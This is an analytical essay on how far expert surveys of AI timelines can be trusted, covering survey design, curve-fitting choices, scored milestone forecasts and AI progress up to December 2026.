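A low response rate matters most if people with strong opinions are the most likely to answer. Katja Grace's 2025 *FAQ* for AI Impacts explains how the organisers tried to prevent this. They wrote to each researcher individually, described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50. In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. Respondents also resembled non-respondents in most of the ways the organisers could check.

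A bigger limitation is that the respondents study AI rather than its future. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. Knowledge of the technology also doesn't easily explain some of the differences between respondents. In 2016, those with first degrees from Asia expected it to take 30 years for machines to outperform people at every task, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74.

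The surveys cover what machines could feasibly do, not what people will adopt. For the question about tasks, respondents also assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which presumably excludes a world war or a global ban on AI research. The surveys therefore leave out much of what stopped the Moon base and breeder reactors. Governments cut the budget for the Moon base, and electricity companies declined to buy the reactors.

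The wording of the questions changes the dates by decades. The organisers asked some people about tasks and others about occupations. They also asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach each of three probabilities, and asked the other half how likely the event was within each of three periods. Both methods should give the same forecast, but in 2023 Grace and colleagues found that the first group gave machines an even chance of surpassing people at every task within 17 years, while the second group gave them an even chance within 34. The published date combines the two because nobody knows which is more accurate.

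People who cite a survey choose which of its results to report. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for full automation, and six of those gave only the earlier date, which was for tasks.

### How the surveys lose "never"

In all three surveys, the organisers averaged the gamma curves they had fitted to each person's answers. Every gamma curve eventually rises to 100%, so the average does too. The published result would therefore show AI eventually arriving whatever the researchers answered, so it is not evidence that they agree it will.

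Some respondents typed "never" or "infinity" where the form asked for a number of years. The organisers replaced these answers with 100 million years, but this does not preserve the respondents' doubt. If someone answers 20 years for a 10% chance, 50 years for a 50% chance and "never" for a 90% chance, the best-fitting gamma curve goes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about a century. Adamczewski found the same fault in real answers, where a curve that could not match all three points tended to match two and miss the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

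Few people typed "never", though. Adamczewski reports a mean wait of 457,000 years for a 90% chance on the tasks question, which one "never" in about 220 answers would produce. On the occupations question the mean was about a million years, which would take one "never" in a hundred. Müller and Bostrom's survey offered "never" as a box to tick, and a far larger share chose it for the 90% chance. The respondents and definitions were different, but people are probably also more likely to choose an answer if the form offers it.

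Suppose respondents answered as though the technology would certainly arrive, but privately thought there was a 10% chance it never would. Every probability on the published curve for tasks should then be multiplied by 0.9.

| Year | Published chance | Chance allowing 10% for "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 20% | 18% |
| 2047 | 50% | 45% |
| 2110 | 80% | 72% |
| Distant future | 100% | 90% |

If experts think there is a 10% chance that the technology never arrives, but left that doubt out of their survey answers, correcting for it moves the date for an even chance only from 2047 to some time in the 2050s. The date for an 80% chance moves far more, because the published curve would have to reach 89% first, and the corrected chance never exceeds 90%. If their answers already included the doubt, the middle of the published curve is right, but the curve should level off at 90%. In both cases,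 you can hardly tell from the median, the number people quote, whether experts think there is a 10% chance of "never".

The raw answers show less agreement than the smooth curves. In 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years, and at least 15% of respondents gave zero. Adamczewski found that the fitted curves for 2080 and 2100 fell into two large clusters, near 0% and near 100%. Someone who answered zero may still expect full automation eventually, but the respondents did not agree that it was coming this century.

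The respondents gave all these dates in October 2023 or earlier, so the dates are a record of past opinion. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon".

### Forecasts that have come due

The surveys also asked about narrower milestones. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that the experts of 2016 had expected nine of these by early 2023 and that ten had happened. Levermore gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. The experts did slightly better than answering 50% to everything, which would score 0.25. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 50% further away or a third closer.

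Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, was more impressed at first. He counted six milestones where the 2016 panel had been too optimistic and six where it had been too pessimistic. One of his best examples is writing a good high-school history essay, which he says the panel predicted for 2023, exactly the right year. But he seems to have used the median answer to only one form of the question. The estimate that combines both forms was 2026, three years too late.

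The table uses the combined estimates for seven of the 2016 milestones.

| Milestone | 2016 estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Late: not done by 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | About on time: 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Late: not done by 2023 |
| Write simple, readable programs from examples | 2024 | Early: 2021 |
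| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Early: 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | More than 20 years early |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top journals | About 2060 | More than 30 years early |

The last verdict is slightly generous, because the full description requires AI to do this routinely and to choose the theorems itself. But the general result is clear. In October 2026 an Anthropic system found the core of a proof that refuted a famous conjecture in computer science, with no human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward. In 2023 researchers had given AI an even chance of solving a problem of that kind within 27 years, but it took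 only three.

The 2022 panel was much worse than the 2016 one on the milestones that had arrived by the time Alexander wrote. Nine came earlier than the panel predicted and none came later. Some had already happened by the time of the survey, including the poker victory, which the panel expected in 2027. Alexander's judges ruled that ChatGPT achieved five more about three months after the survey, when the panel had expected them to take between four and ten years.

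Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem instead of calculating a date. If a milestone seems "about six years away" whenever anyone asks, some panel will eventually be right by luck. The surveys partly fit this explanation. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later, halfway between the zero years expected if experts had kept to their dates and the six expected if they had kept giving the same number of years. Experts also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order.

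These results still support experts' predictions about direction more than their predictions about timing. Experts expected AI to reach these milestones eventually, and it has now reached many of them, including the two that seemed most remote in 2016. But most of the milestones were bounded tasks with a fairly clear test of success, so reaching them doesn't show that the same experts are right about AI that can do every task.

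In a later survey, described in Dean and Lifland's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people predicted AI's progress in 2025. One question was about FrontierMath, a set of problems that usually take specialists hours or days. By the end of 2024, an OpenAI system had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. So people's accuracy in predicting test scores a year ahead is little help in deciding whose twenty-year forecast to believe.

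### The panels of 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has surveyed a panel of AI experts repeatedly since June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first three rounds covered general progress, AI in science, and AI's social effects. Members spent a median of 44 minutes on each round, compared with 12 minutes for the 2016 survey. The median expert expected AI to use 7% of American electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040.

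Experts on the panel disagreed widely about more ambitious achievements. They were asked for the chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The middle half gave answers from 30% to 81%, and a tenth gave 10% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, was resolved within about a year.

The institute also asked the panel about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 28% chance of slow progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected, because the question had asked what share of the panel would *say* in 2030 that each scenario fitted best. An expert who was certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the others to call it rapid would have answered 25% for "rapid". The institute corrected its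 report, as the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025) notes, and now says that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid".

METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a smaller survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, asked them what would follow if AI passed certain tests of research ability. Asking this before anyone knows the results is a good way to find out where experts differ. But with only eight specialists, their median answer depends on the two people in the middle.

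According to Grace and colleagues, the median date for general AI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, so the expected wait fell from 16 years to six. For most of fusion power's history, its predicted date moved later.

Definitions still matter as much as they did in the older surveys, because the same group can be quoted as believers or sceptics depending on the definition used. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. But *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally profound.

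### What has arrived by December 2026

AI in December 2026 does well on most of the features that separated successful technologies from the rest. It is improving on something buyers pay for. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. AI also has products and customers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Many of them pay nothing, but companies and individuals spend heavily on AI that writes programs. Closing any single government programme could not end the work.

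AI does less well on having independent routes to success. Several companies compete, but they all train large neural networks in broadly similar ways, so an obstacle that stopped one might stop them all.

AI also still fails at some tasks. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) reports a test of whether two AI models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

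The 2016 panel expected AI to drive lorries as well as people do by 2027. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

So it helps to split "AI is coming" into three forecasts:

- **Particular capabilities.** Fluent translation, essay writing, programming and research mathematics have arrived, and all but the last are in wide use.
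- **Full automation of work.** Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people have not yet arrived, even as a demonstration.
- **Superintelligence.** AI far beyond the ablest people at everything has not yet arrived either, and experts agreed about it much less.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better than people. The median estimate of the chance that AI would then be *vastly* better at every profession was 10% after two years and 60% after thirty. If there is a 90% chance that machines ever surpass people at every task, the chance that they do so and become vastly better at every profession within another thirty years is 54%, which is well short of the certainty implied by calling superintelligence "only a question of when".

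### Why the agreement may now deserve weight

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. Patel never doubted where AI was heading, but someone who changes a forecast and points to the result that prompted it is more informative than someone who has always expected the same thing, because other people can check the result.

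Ege Erdil, the main doubter about speed, also expects the technology to arrive. He co-founded Mechanize, an AI start-up, and had earlier argued publicly that transformative AI was several decades away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and only about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself quickly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. Patel and Erdil therefore disagree mainly about timing. We can't tell from Erdil's median what chance he gives to full automation never arriving, except that it is at most 50%.

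Since 2022, AI experts have mostly expected advances too late, at least in language and mathematics, whereas RAND's panels and the fusion researchers kept expecting them too early. When a technology keeps passing its milestones ahead of schedule, the formula for missed dates is no reason to lower confidence in it. Today's forecasters can also try AI systems themselves and measure how much each new version improves, while those of the 1960s were imagining machines that nobody had built.

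### Why it may not

Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet error doesn't undermine their broader argument. Drawing on research into when expert judgement can be trusted, they argued that we shouldn't expect experts to be very good at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. It has never arrived, so experts haven't had the chance to learn from being wrong about when it would. Grace likewise writes in the FAQ that "there seems little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable", though they may still be better than the guesses policymakers would otherwise use. Surveying thousands of experts also doesn't produce thousands of independent judgements, because they read the same papers and watch the same systems improve.

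The word "every" makes full automation a much harder forecast than it sounds. A function such as video calling needs only one of several devices to work. Full automation needs AI to master all the abilities that work requires. Suppose there are 20 such abilities, and AI has a 95% chance of eventually mastering each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it masters them all is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

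An expert could have good reason to expect AI to gain each ability needed for full automation and still be overconfident that it will gain them all. One general method has improved many of these abilities together, so the chance of AI gaining them all should be higher than if they were independent. But a few tasks that AI couldn't do would be enough to prevent full automation, even if AI did most of the world's work.

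Erdil's dates differ from those of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote an influential forecast of very rapid progress, partly for a related reason. Epoch AI cites the two as forecasters who disagree about whether better test scores will lead to wider effects. So far those effects look modest compared with the scores. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That counts against the view that test scores would turn into automated jobs almost at once, but not against forecasts of what is feasible, since companies take years to reorganise.

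Progress in mathematics might also mislead people about AI's general ability, as chess once did. Muehlhauser quotes an account of the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that understanding great chess playing would take them to the core of human intelligence. The computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. A computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics easy for an AI system to practise, but nobody can check a business strategy or a friendship that way. However, the systems that now prove theorems also write programs, translate and answer questions about medicine. That breadth is a much better sign of general ability than chess was, but Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method suggests that it doesn't yet extend to all of AI research, the field the systems' builders know best.
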